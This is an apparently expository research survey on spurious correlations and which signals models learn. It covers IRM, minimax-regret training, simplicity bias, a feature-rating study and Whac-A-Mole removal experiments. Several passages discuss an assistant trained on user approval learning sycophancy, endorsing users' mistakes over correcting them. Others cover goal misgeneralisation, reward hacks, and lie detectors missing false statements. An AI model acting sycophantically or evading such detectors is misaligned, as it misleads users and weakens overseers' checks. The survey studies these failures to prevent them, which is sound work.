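Suppose an assistant's developers have approval data from a public forum and from a panel of experts. Among approved answers, agreement with the user averages 3 in the forum data and 1 in the expert data, while confident style averages 1 in the forum data and 3 in the expert data. The averages have the opposite sign among disapproved answers, and all variances are 1. Neither signal is stable by itself, but their sum averages 4 in both settings, so the best classifier gives it the same weight in both. IRM would therefore treat the sum as a stable signal. A third setting in which both signals average 1 would show that it isn't, because the sum would average only 2 there. In general, each setting adds one equation that such a combination has to satisfy, and a solution exists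 as long as there are at least as many unwanted signals as settings.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more discouraging result for non-linear models by constructing a predictor that uses only the intended signals on inputs typical of the training settings, and all the signals elsewhere. It matches the ideal predictor on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data and comes very close to satisfying the IRM condition. But in a sufficiently distant setting where the unwanted correlations are reversed, it is wrong almost every time. Additional settings rule out this predictor only if together they roughly cover the situations that will arise in deployment.

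### Methods that need fewer settings

The linear count is a limit on IRM, and other methods can need fewer settings by using more information from each one. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same linear model with normally distributed signals. Its first method computes the average input for one class in each setting. These averages differ between settings only because of the unwanted signals, so the directions in which they differ are the ones to project out. With two classes whose averages mirror each other, the method needs one more setting than there are unwanted dimensions, as IRM does. If there are $k$ classes and each contributes new directions, $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ settings are enough for $d_s$ unwanted dimensions.

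Their second method compares variances and needs only two settings. It assumes that all unwanted signals have the same variance within a setting, and that this variance differs between the two settings. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other then cancels the intended signals and reveals every unwanted direction at once.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, make a weaker assumption about variances. In each setting, the covariance matrix of the unwanted signals may be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary, as long as it also contains a random component. Their algorithm divides the settings into groups. It keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across the first group, then repeats this on the remaining combinations with a new group each round. A mixture of unwanted signals may happen to match across one group, but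 is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round roughly halves the number of unwanted dimensions, so 1,000 dimensions take about ten rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of settings needed grows only as $O(\log d_s)$, treating the size of each group as constant up to logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes a linear mixture, normally distributed signals, unlimited data from each setting and a known number of intended dimensions. Under the same assumptions, both IRM and ordinary training can still fail when there are no more settings than unwanted dimensions.

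| Method | Settings needed for 100 unwanted dimensions | What must vary between settings |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 101 | Averages and variances of unwanted signals |
| Subspace recovery from averages, 2 classes | 101 | Averages |
| Subspace recovery from averages, 10 classes | 11 | Averages, in different directions for different classes |
| Subspace recovery from variances | 2 | One variance shared by all unwanted signals |
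| Iterative feature matching | Proportional to log 100 | Covariances, with a random component |

The lower counts come from stronger or more specific assumptions about how settings differ. Chen and colleagues mention that a constant number of settings would also suffice in their model, but they call the algorithm that achieves this extremely brittle. They also could not apply their full method to images of digits, because its first stage ignores the labels and would not have extracted useful features.

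Wang and colleagues applied subspace recovery to features from a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The method based on averages raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 62.9% to 76.1%, and the one based on variances raised it to 82.5%. However, the two settings were photographs with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds, so the researchers had to know what the unwanted signal was.

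Even with enough settings, the practical version of IRM may not use them properly. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the usual implementation adds a penalty only when multiplying all the outputs by a constant would reduce the loss in some setting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) gives an example with two signals, the shape of a digit and its colour. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one setting and 75% in another. The exact version of IRM ignores colour, but the linear version behind the usual implementation relies on it more than ordinary training does.

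In a setting Kamath and colleagues considered, where colour was right only 10% of the time, the squared loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the linear version. All three still followed shape in their yes-or-no decisions, so they differed in confidence. Adding more settings would not help the linear version if colour was right more than 72% of the time in each. Any two different settings of this kind are enough for the exact version.

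### A test on text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on three text classification datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots). The researchers created an unwanted signal in each dataset in three ways. In one version, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other, and never in the test. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT.

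IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training across all nine combinations when the unwanted signal was reversed. On book reviews with inserted words, for example, accuracy was 67.2% with IRM and 11.7% with ordinary training. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, because it discarded a signal that was predictive there.

The researchers also used biographies in which gender predicted profession 99% of the time in one setting and 80% in the other. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions, measured with that correlation reversed, rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. A more meaningful signal was harder to remove without losing accuracy. In film reviews where an actor's name was correlated with the verdict, a strong penalty reduced the effect of misleading names but lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%.

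Two settings worked well in these experiments, but each experiment targeted only one unwanted signal, whose strength the researchers had deliberately varied. This is close to the easiest case in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory. The experiments do not test whether two settings can expose ten unwanted signals, some of which might compensate for one another as in the forum example.

### Searching for the cases where a model fails

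In reinforcement learning, developers can often generate new situations, so they can search for distinguishing examples during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that led to behaviour similar to that of the intended goal in training. In the paper's main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

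Suppose the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that only finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average may therefore return this mouse's policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it will happen.

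Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mixture of mazes with an adversary that selects mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent actually gets. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary selects more of those mazes. An adversary that selected for low reward instead might choose mazes that no agent could solve, where there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in deployment, for any mixture of the available mazes.

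This guarantee does not depend on the number of proxy goals. Developers don't need to list them, because the adversary responds to whatever failure the current agent has. However, the guarantee requires that training can include situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxies, and that the reward is reliable in those situations.

In experiments with three simple grid worlds, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In the world with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most flexible adversary, when given the exact best reward for every level, worked in all three worlds at every positive fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000.

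Without access to the best achievable reward, the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's record. Adversarial training with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests, where high rewards were hard to reach by chance. When no distinguishing levels existed at the start, the approach worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

### The need for trusted labels

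Having many unwanted signals need not be a serious obstacle if the label is correct whenever the signals disagree. In the simplest case, about $\log_2 k$ random examples rule out $k$ unwanted signals, and minimax regret doesn't depend on how many there are. Unreliable labels matter much more than the number of unwanted signals.

Suppose the label sides with the intended signal in a fraction $c$ of the examples where it conflicts with one particular unwanted signal. After $m$ such examples, the intended signal leads by $(2c-1)m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{c(1-c)m}$ if the label errors are independent. For the lead to reach two standard deviations, developers need

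$$m = \frac{16\,c(1-c)}{(2c-1)^2}$$

examples. That is 21 examples if the labels are right 70% of the time, 96 at 60% and 396 at 55%. At 50%, no number is enough. Below 50%, every additional example tends to favour the unwanted signal. The users who approved 20 corrections and 30 endorsements of their mistakes would be in this last group.

Labels are also likely to be least reliable where developers need them most. A program can check a logic puzzle, and a simulator records where the cheese is. But a person who can't verify an assistant's answer may judge it by how confident it sounds or whether it matches what they already believe. When an example is meant to distinguish correctness from one of these signals, a label based on that signal defeats the example's purpose.

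More varied data cannot correct an error that is the same in every training setting. If users in every setting prefer agreement to correctness to the same degree, agreement has a stable relation to approval, and IRM provides no basis for discarding it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in the rare situations their method seeks out. The search could then make the problem worse. If the reward favoured endorsing users' mistakes, an assistant that corrected them would have high regret in conversations where users were wrong, and the adversary would select more of those conversations until the assistant learned to agree.

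## Which signal does a model learn when several predict the target?

When developers lack trusted examples that separate the signals, several strategies fit the training data equally well, and the learner's inductive biases determine which one appears first. These biases also suggest which strategy would replace the first if developers removed it. Researchers measure them by training a model on data where two signals agree and testing it on data where they disagree.

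### Easy signals tend to win

In an early experiment on this question, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, and the third was irrelevant. They then tested how well a linear decoder could read each property from the network's activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture. The harder property to read in a pair was sometimes even harder to read than it had been before training, although it predicted every label. The order was the same in two different architectures, and it matched how easily the decoder could read the properties from untrained networks.

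Hermann and Lampinen also compared an easy signal with a harder but more reliable one. The hard signal matched the label 90% of the time, but the network had to compute an exclusive-or to extract it. The network preferred the easy signal even when it was right only 80% of the time. Under the additive rule, the hard signal would have had a strength of 2.20 and the easy one 1.39.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) extended this approach to more than two cues and found a consistent order of preference across three kinds of network. On photographs of faces, the networks generally preferred ethnicity, followed by gender and age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, so the networks were probably also using a cue that the researchers had not labelled, which the ranking could not include.

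### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in proportion to its current errors. If the model quickly learns one signal, its errors shrink on every example containing that signal, leaving little error to drive learning of a second one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper describes a network trained to tell brightened pictures of dogs from darkened pictures of cats. Tests on unaltered pictures showed that the network had learned to use only brightness.

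Suppose agreement with the user and confident style both predict approval perfectly, but agreement is three times as large in the model's input. The model is a logistic regression whose weights start at zero. Each weight grows at a rate equal to its signal's size times the error, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The table compares training on confident style alone with training on both signals.

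| Training time | Error, style alone | Log-odds from style, alone | Error, both signals | Log-odds from style, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.18 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.57 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

By time 100, a model trained on confident style alone assigns 99% probability to the correct label. The model trained on both signals would assign it only 67% from style alone, because agreement has contributed nine times as much as style to the log-odds. If developers now removed agreement, the error would jump from 0.1% to 33%, and further training would increase the model's reliance on confident style.

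*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the network's internal representation of the data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a linear approximation of a neural network. In a worked example on the companion page to *Gradient Starvation*, the second feature's strength stays at 2 while the first's rises from 2 to 8. The network learns the first feature faster and eventually fails to learn the second.

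If vanishing error is the cause, keeping the model from becoming too confident should help. A penalty on large outputs, called spectral decoupling, raised test accuracy from 24% to 68% on digits whose colours predicted one label in training and the opposite label at test time. The network still used colour, but less confidently, and it had also learned more about shape. The researchers used test data to tune the penalty, so this result supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show how well developers could do without such data.

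### Predictiveness and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a signal's predictiveness from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. Enlarging the circle made a standard image network rely on it more, although the circle's colour predicted the label no better than before. This may help explain why networks that classify birds use the background, which often covers more of the photograph than the bird does.

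More data can overcome a difference in availability, but only if the harder signal predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this by treating learning as data compression. A strategy takes $L$ bits to describe and wastes $d$ bits per training example through imperfect predictions. With $N$ examples, its total cost is $L + Nd$, and the learner picks the cheapest strategy. It therefore switches from an easy signal to a hard one at

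$$N = \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{d_{\text{easy}} - d_{\text{hard}}}.$$

If the hard signal takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. If it saves 0.01 bits per example, the learner switches at 100,000. If the two signals predict equally well, the learner never switches.

Marty and colleagues estimated the description length $L$ from how quickly a network learned each signal in isolation. They tested the theory on images of digits with colours and watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In one set-up, more data moved networks from colour to the intended signal, the digit's shape, but in another it moved them from shape to watermarks, which were harder to learn but more predictive. The theory treats signals as separate alternatives, whereas the networks shifted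 gradually and used both signals around the switching point.

Availability depends on the model as well as the signal. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and a simpler network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on data with six signals. Five were easy to learn, and each matched the label 60% of the time. The sixth always matched the label, but to use it the network had to work out which bits in a string mattered and whether an odd or even number of them were ones. Under the additive rule, the perfect signal would easily outweigh the other five, whose combined strength is 2.03. But with 8,000 examples, both networks usually struggled to learn it once the string had ten or more bits. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the MLP but often made the transformer worse. The two networks also differed in size and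 training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

Developers could try to change a model's preference for easy signals by teaching the hard signal first. In *Representation biases* (2025), this narrowed but did not close the gap between how strongly a network represented an easy feature and a hard one.

### Rating 37 features of text

An August 2026 study measured such preferences in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using 37 features that a passage of text can have or lack. Some were superficial, such as capital letters or a planted nonsense word. Others concerned style, structure or content, including whether a passage made a false claim, gave harmful advice or went along with a user's mistake.

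In each contest, the researcher trained a classifier on passages in which two features always coincided. For example, one class might contain only code with Spanish text and the other only English prose. The classifier then had to sort Spanish prose and English code. If it grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, it had learned language instead of the difference between code and prose. The researcher trained on each pair of features in both directions, and the reverse of this example would be English code against Spanish prose. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave usable data, which made 1,326 contests.

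The study compared two main ways of building a classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model until it answers with the right class. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and computes a weighted sum of its activations, averaged over the passage.

The margin of a contest is the average log-odds by which the classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the test passages. The researcher gave each feature a rating $r$ such that

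$$\text{margin}(A, B) \approx r_A - r_B.$$

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' ratings predicts the result for that pair. If three features had ratings of 6, 2 and −1, the first should beat the second by 4 and the third by 7. To test the ratings, the researcher repeatedly fitted them to all pairs except one and predicted the result for the omitted pair.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | Probe |
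|---|---|---|
| Variation in margins explained ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Groups of three features with a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The last row shows how often $A$ beat $C$ when $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, so it did not explain the results.

Both features in each contest were perfectly reliable in training, so these ratings measure something closer to availability. The strengths in Alavi's additive rule instead measure how reliable a signal is. The ratings also apply only to a particular model and training method.

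Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) had some of the highest ratings, perhaps because they affect the whole passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. For example, a fine-tuned classifier that could use either emotional tone or lying sorted an unemotional passage by its tone, even though the passage contained the extreme lie that underground clockwork engines cause the tides.

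Fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, raised the ratings of all the safety-related features. Harmfulness became considerably more competitive, but the others gained less and mostly remained weak.

### Why probes and fine-tuning differ

The probe results have a simple approximate explanation. Suppose Spanish text shifts the average activation by a vector $a$ and code shifts it by $b$, while English and prose shift it by $-a$ and $-b$. The two training classes are then centred on $a+b$ and $-a-b$, so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction $a+b$. Spanish prose lies at $a-b$ and receives the score

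$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = |a|^2 - |b|^2.$$

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more, and a feature's rating is roughly the squared size of its shift. Fine-tuning can change the activations, so this formula may not apply there. Rankings from probing and fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63. Planted words and symbols in particular ranked much higher under fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest.

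The formula also predicts that reversing the correlation won't change which feature wins. This was almost always true of probes but not of fine-tuning. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hesitant, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When the classes were confident and sad versus hesitant and happy, it learned confidence. Reversal also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging. Such changes usually happened when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but the researcher found no general explanation. A single rating might therefore fail to predict whether the approval assistant would learn agreement or confident style.

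In another experiment, the researcher tried to distinguish the features by adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, with the label that matched the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the ratings were more than about 12.7 apart, and most of these failures involved safety-related features. If the intended feature is code and the added examples are English code, the combined rule "Spanish or code" still fits all the training data but misclassifies Spanish prose.

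### Naming the intended feature

Another option is to tell the model which feature to use. The researcher added instructions such as to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and usually also when that feature had been losing. Some of the strongest features lost ground when named. At 27B, naming worked well even for lying. (Inoculation prompting also names a feature during training, but it names the unwanted behaviour.)

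Naming had almost no effect on the probe that averaged activations over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed how the model represented the passage.

Instructions had mixed effects in an earlier experiment without weight updates. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave 16 examples to two versions of GPT-3, with two features that predicted the label equally well. In the version trained to follow instructions, naming the less standard feature, such as punctuation instead of sentiment, raised the share of predictions that matched it from 30.5% to 54.7%. In the older version, the share fell slightly, from 46.9% to 44.5%. The instruction-trained model still relied on sentiment when told to use a feature such as punctuation,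 so an instruction may not overcome a strong preference.

Developers who name the intended feature don't need to list the unwanted ones. But they have to be able to describe what they want, and the model has to interpret the description correctly.

### Detectors and policies

The low ratings of safety-related features are a problem for detectors. If developers train a detector on sycophantic replies, nearly all of which come from conversations with users seeking reassurance, the detector may learn to recognise those users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

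Lie detectors may have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many probes missed false statements when a model played a character with false beliefs. It proposed that the probes may have tracked how likely a statement was, whether it matched the character's beliefs, or whether the model was following its instructions. However, a detector for a weak feature can still work. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compared its detector's features with ratings of attributes such as flattery and failure to correct the user. It concluded that the features tracked sycophancy rather than surface properties such as length.

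The low ratings could be reassuring for policies, meaning models trained to act or write, because if approved replies happened to be both sycophantic and formal, training might mainly teach the model to be formal. But factual accuracy, often the intended signal, was also among the weakest features. Recognising sycophancy in a finished reply is a different task from producing it, so the ratings don't predict how readily reinforcement learning will produce sycophancy, or which reward hack a model will find first.

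Some evidence suggests that similar preferences affect policies. In a smaller test with 21 features, the August 2026 study trained models to write differently depending on the class, for example cheerfully or gloomily. When two features had clearly different ratings, the model's behaviour always depended on the feature the classifier had learned. Reward models followed the same ranking.

Unlike those tests, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had an intended feature and negative text when it didn't. An unwanted feature coincided with the intended one, except in some examples where it appeared alone. When the intended feature was easiest to detect, the model needed none of these examples in training to earn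 high rewards on prompts with only the unwanted feature. For three intended features that were harder to detect, the examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning learned to choose tools such as web search or code execution based on irrelevant cues in the prompt. The cues increased unnecessary tool use by up to 39% and had a much greater effect when their meaning matched the tool. This suggests that a model's existing associations affect which unwanted signal it learns.

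### How far the ratings can be trusted

The August 2026 study's main results come from classifiers rather than policies, and compare only two signals at a time. The ranking from these pairs did not carry over straightforwardly when the researcher tested six coinciding features at once, so developers may not be able to use it to reliably predict which signal a model would rely on after each removal. When two features were nearly equal, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

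A human designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did much of the work, including generating the passages and running the experiments. The author checked samples of the output but did not review the code in detail, and was most worried about how the passages were generated. They thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

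## What do networks do when one signal is taken away?

The August 2026 study rated competing signals in pairs, with both present during training. Other researchers have removed a signal and measured how the network used the rest. Some changed the training data, for instance by giving every photograph a random background. Others blocked the signal inside the model without changing the data.

### Cars in misleading surroundings

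In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested how well image networks and existing methods for removing unwanted signals cope with several such signals at once. The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The exceptions are independent, so both signals are wrong in only one image in 400.

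The researchers used existing training methods that need labels for the unwanted signals, and tried labelling the background, the object or both. Domain-independent training gives the network a separate output layer for each value of the labelled signal. Subsampling discards images until that signal no longer predicts the type of car. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues reported.

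| Training method | Ordinary images | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Domain-independent, background labelled | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Subsampling, background labelled | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Domain-independent, object labelled | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Subsampling, object labelled | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
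| Domain-independent, both labelled | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

Each method that removed one signal had lower accuracy when only the other signal was misleading. Subsampling by object had the largest drop, from 82.3% to 32.9% on misleading backgrounds.

Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the remaining signal, but the loss of the other signal's support, as in Alavi's additive rule, could also explain it. If a network stopped using the background and relied on the object as much as before, its accuracy when only the object misleads should fall between the earlier results of 86.4%, when the background helped, and 28.4%, when it hurt. The results with the background labelled, 67.7% and 56.2%, are in that range, and the same argument applies to the results with the object labelled. The networks' reliance on the remaining signal may also have changed.

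The last two columns support this reading. If a network ignores the background, a misleading background shouldn't change its accuracy, and in both rows with the background labelled, the two accuracies are within two points of each other. The lowest accuracy in each row is also higher than the 28.4% from ordinary training, although subsampling by object raised it by only about two points.

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found a similar pattern with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples an early version of the network got wrong. The method reduced the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the gap for misleading objects from 10.1 to 16.4. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. Randomising the background and the object in every training image raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1%.

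Some methods try to infer the unwanted signal from a briefly trained network, on the theory that networks learn shortcuts first. This is difficult when there are two shortcuts, as in UrbanCars, where the shortcuts are the background and an object. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one of these methods, reduced a different shortcut's gap depending on which pass the network came from. With the network from the first pass, it reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 4.2 points but increased the object gap from 11.2 to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, it reduced the object gap to 6.8 but increased the background gap to 21.5.

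Li and colleagues also proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble. It trains one output layer for each kind of edit, such as a changed background, and another layer that sets how much weight each output layer gets for a given image. Accuracy was 94.6% when only the background was misleading, 94.0% when only the object was, and 90.8% when both were. Developers have to know the kinds of unwanted signal in advance, but they don't need to label them in each image.

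### A watermark nobody planted

The same researchers found an unwanted signal in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, probably because they come from carton factories. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

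Substitution was much weaker on ImageNet than in UrbanCars. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with randomly added watermarks reduced the accuracy loss from watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the loss from misleading backgrounds barely changed, from 5.19 to 5.34 points. Editing the texture or background of the training images instead increased the gain in carton accuracy from adding a watermark from 30 to 36 points, but this is a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

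These experiments retrained only the last layer, so the network could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones, which may partly explain why the changes were small. Larger models trained on more data also had mixed results. For example, a network trained on a billion Instagram images relied less on watermarks than one of the same design trained on ImageNet, but slightly more on backgrounds.

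### Cats and dogs with four planted signals

UrbanCars has only two unwanted signals, so it can't show how the effects of successive removals add up. Alavi tested this on small photographs of cats and dogs with four planted signals: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped grating. Each matched the label in 95% of training images. Alavi removed a signal by randomising it in every training image, and trained networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of removed signals, using five random seeds per set. Alavi then tested the networks on all 16 combinations of helpful and misleading signals.

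| Signals removed | Ordinary test accuracy | Average over 16 combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Patch | 97.6% | 51.6% | 0.3% |
| Patch and border | 96.1% | 53.9% | 2.4% |
| Tint, border and grating | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, border and grating | 84.5% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| All four | 73.0% | 72.4% | 70.9% |

The additive rule predicts that the network will follow the animal only if all four planted signals are removed. Without them, the network can identify the animal about 73% of the time, a strength of about 1.0, while each planted signal has a strength of 2.94, so any one of them outweighs the animal. When only the patch remained, the network scored 95.0% on ordinary images and 50.0% across all combinations, exactly what it would score by following the patch and ignoring the animal. The tint was a partial exception, probably because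 it was faint enough that the network used it less than its reliability would justify.

Removal also lowered ordinary test accuracy from 99.2% to 73.0%, because the planted signals had been more reliable than the network's ability to recognise the animal. Developers who chose among these networks by ordinary test accuracy would pick the one with the worst behaviour.

Alavi then compared accuracy before and after each removal, for every starting set and every combination of signals. This gave 512 comparisons, which fall into three groups.

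| What the removed signal had been doing | Comparisons | Predicted effect | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the network | 256 | Rise | +28.1 points |
| Helping, while another remaining signal misled | 148 | Fall | −32.7 points |
| Helping, while no remaining signal misled | 108 | No change | −8.5 points |

Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. In the middle group, where the rule predicts the Whac-A-Mole effect, accuracy fell in 98.0% of cases. On the worst combination, the network's average margin improved with every additional removal, even when accuracy stayed near zero.

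The last row contradicts the simplest version of the theory. Removing the final planted signal caused most of the loss, an average drop of 24.5 points. The theory assumes that the intended signal is right in these comparisons, but the network often had trouble identifying the animal. In those images, a helpful patch or border had been correcting the network's mistakes. A version of the rule that used each image's measured margins predicted the size of the changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85.

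### Did reliance on the other signals increase?

Lost support alone could explain the declines in the middle group, so Alavi's measurements of each signal's effect on the output are useful. Switching a signal from helpful to misleading changed the network's log-odds by an average of 5.50 in the original networks and 5.27 for the signals that remained after removals. The log-odds scale varies between training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a general increase in reliance on the remaining signals.

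One run did show clear substitution. The original network hardly used the grating, and randomising it changed the output by only 0.08 on average. After Alavi removed the patch, tint and border and retrained the network, randomising the grating changed the output by 2.97. The grating had been equally predictive all along, but developers who measured only the original network would have had reason to think they could safely ignore the grating.

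Redundancy can also hide signals that the network does use. Alavi planted four more signals, for a total of eight, then randomised one at a time and checked whether predictions changed. In three of five runs, this test detected none of them, because the other seven signals outweighed the randomised one. A test based on changes in the margin detected all eight.

In a related experiment, Alavi removed only the first four of the eight signals. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only signals from the second four were misleading. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations and rose in none. The network had learned to ignore four signals, but not to ignore unwanted signals in general. Developers who knew only about the first four would have seen their own tests improve. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes common evaluations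 for checking whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts but not whether it relies on meaningful features.

### Birds with backgrounds and watermarks

Alavi repeated the experiment with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of training images, and a semi-transparent watermark matched it in 90%. This time the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it could already recognise many features of birds.

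| Signals removed | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | Not reported here | 93.4% |
| Watermark | Not reported here | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | Not reported here | Not reported here | 98.2% |

Removing either signal lowered accuracy by a few points in groups where only the other signal was misleading, but accuracy in the worst group improved at each step. The effect was far smaller than with cats and dogs because a pretrained network can identify a bird much more reliably than a small network trained from scratch can tell a cat from a dog. Across all the removals, 12 of 16 accuracies changed consistently by at least one point, and all 12 moved in the direction the additive rule predicts.

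Pretraining also affected how much of the network Alavi had to retrain. With the birds, retraining only the last layer brought accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%. With the cats and dogs, accuracy reached only 19.0%. The earlier layers of the original network had never learned to represent the animal, so removing the unwanted signals couldn't make the last layer use that information.

Faulty edits did more damage when an unwanted signal remained. Alavi randomised the background but pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had originally predicted that the network would tolerate errors in up to 10% of edits. After seeing the failure, Alavi lowered the predicted tolerance to 3% to account for only 21% of the birds being waterbirds.

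### A weak signal can dilute a strong one

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied several shortcuts in transformers. They trained image models on photographs that included backgrounds, watermarks or both, and tested them with these signals scrambled. Models trained with only backgrounds did worst, those trained with only watermarks did better, and those trained with both were in between. Removing the watermark from the combined data would therefore make the model worse on the scrambled images, because the model would rely more on the background.

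Gradient starvation would explain this result, since a watermark that predicts the label leaves less error to drive learning of the background. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may instead learn the combination of background and watermark as a third signal. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

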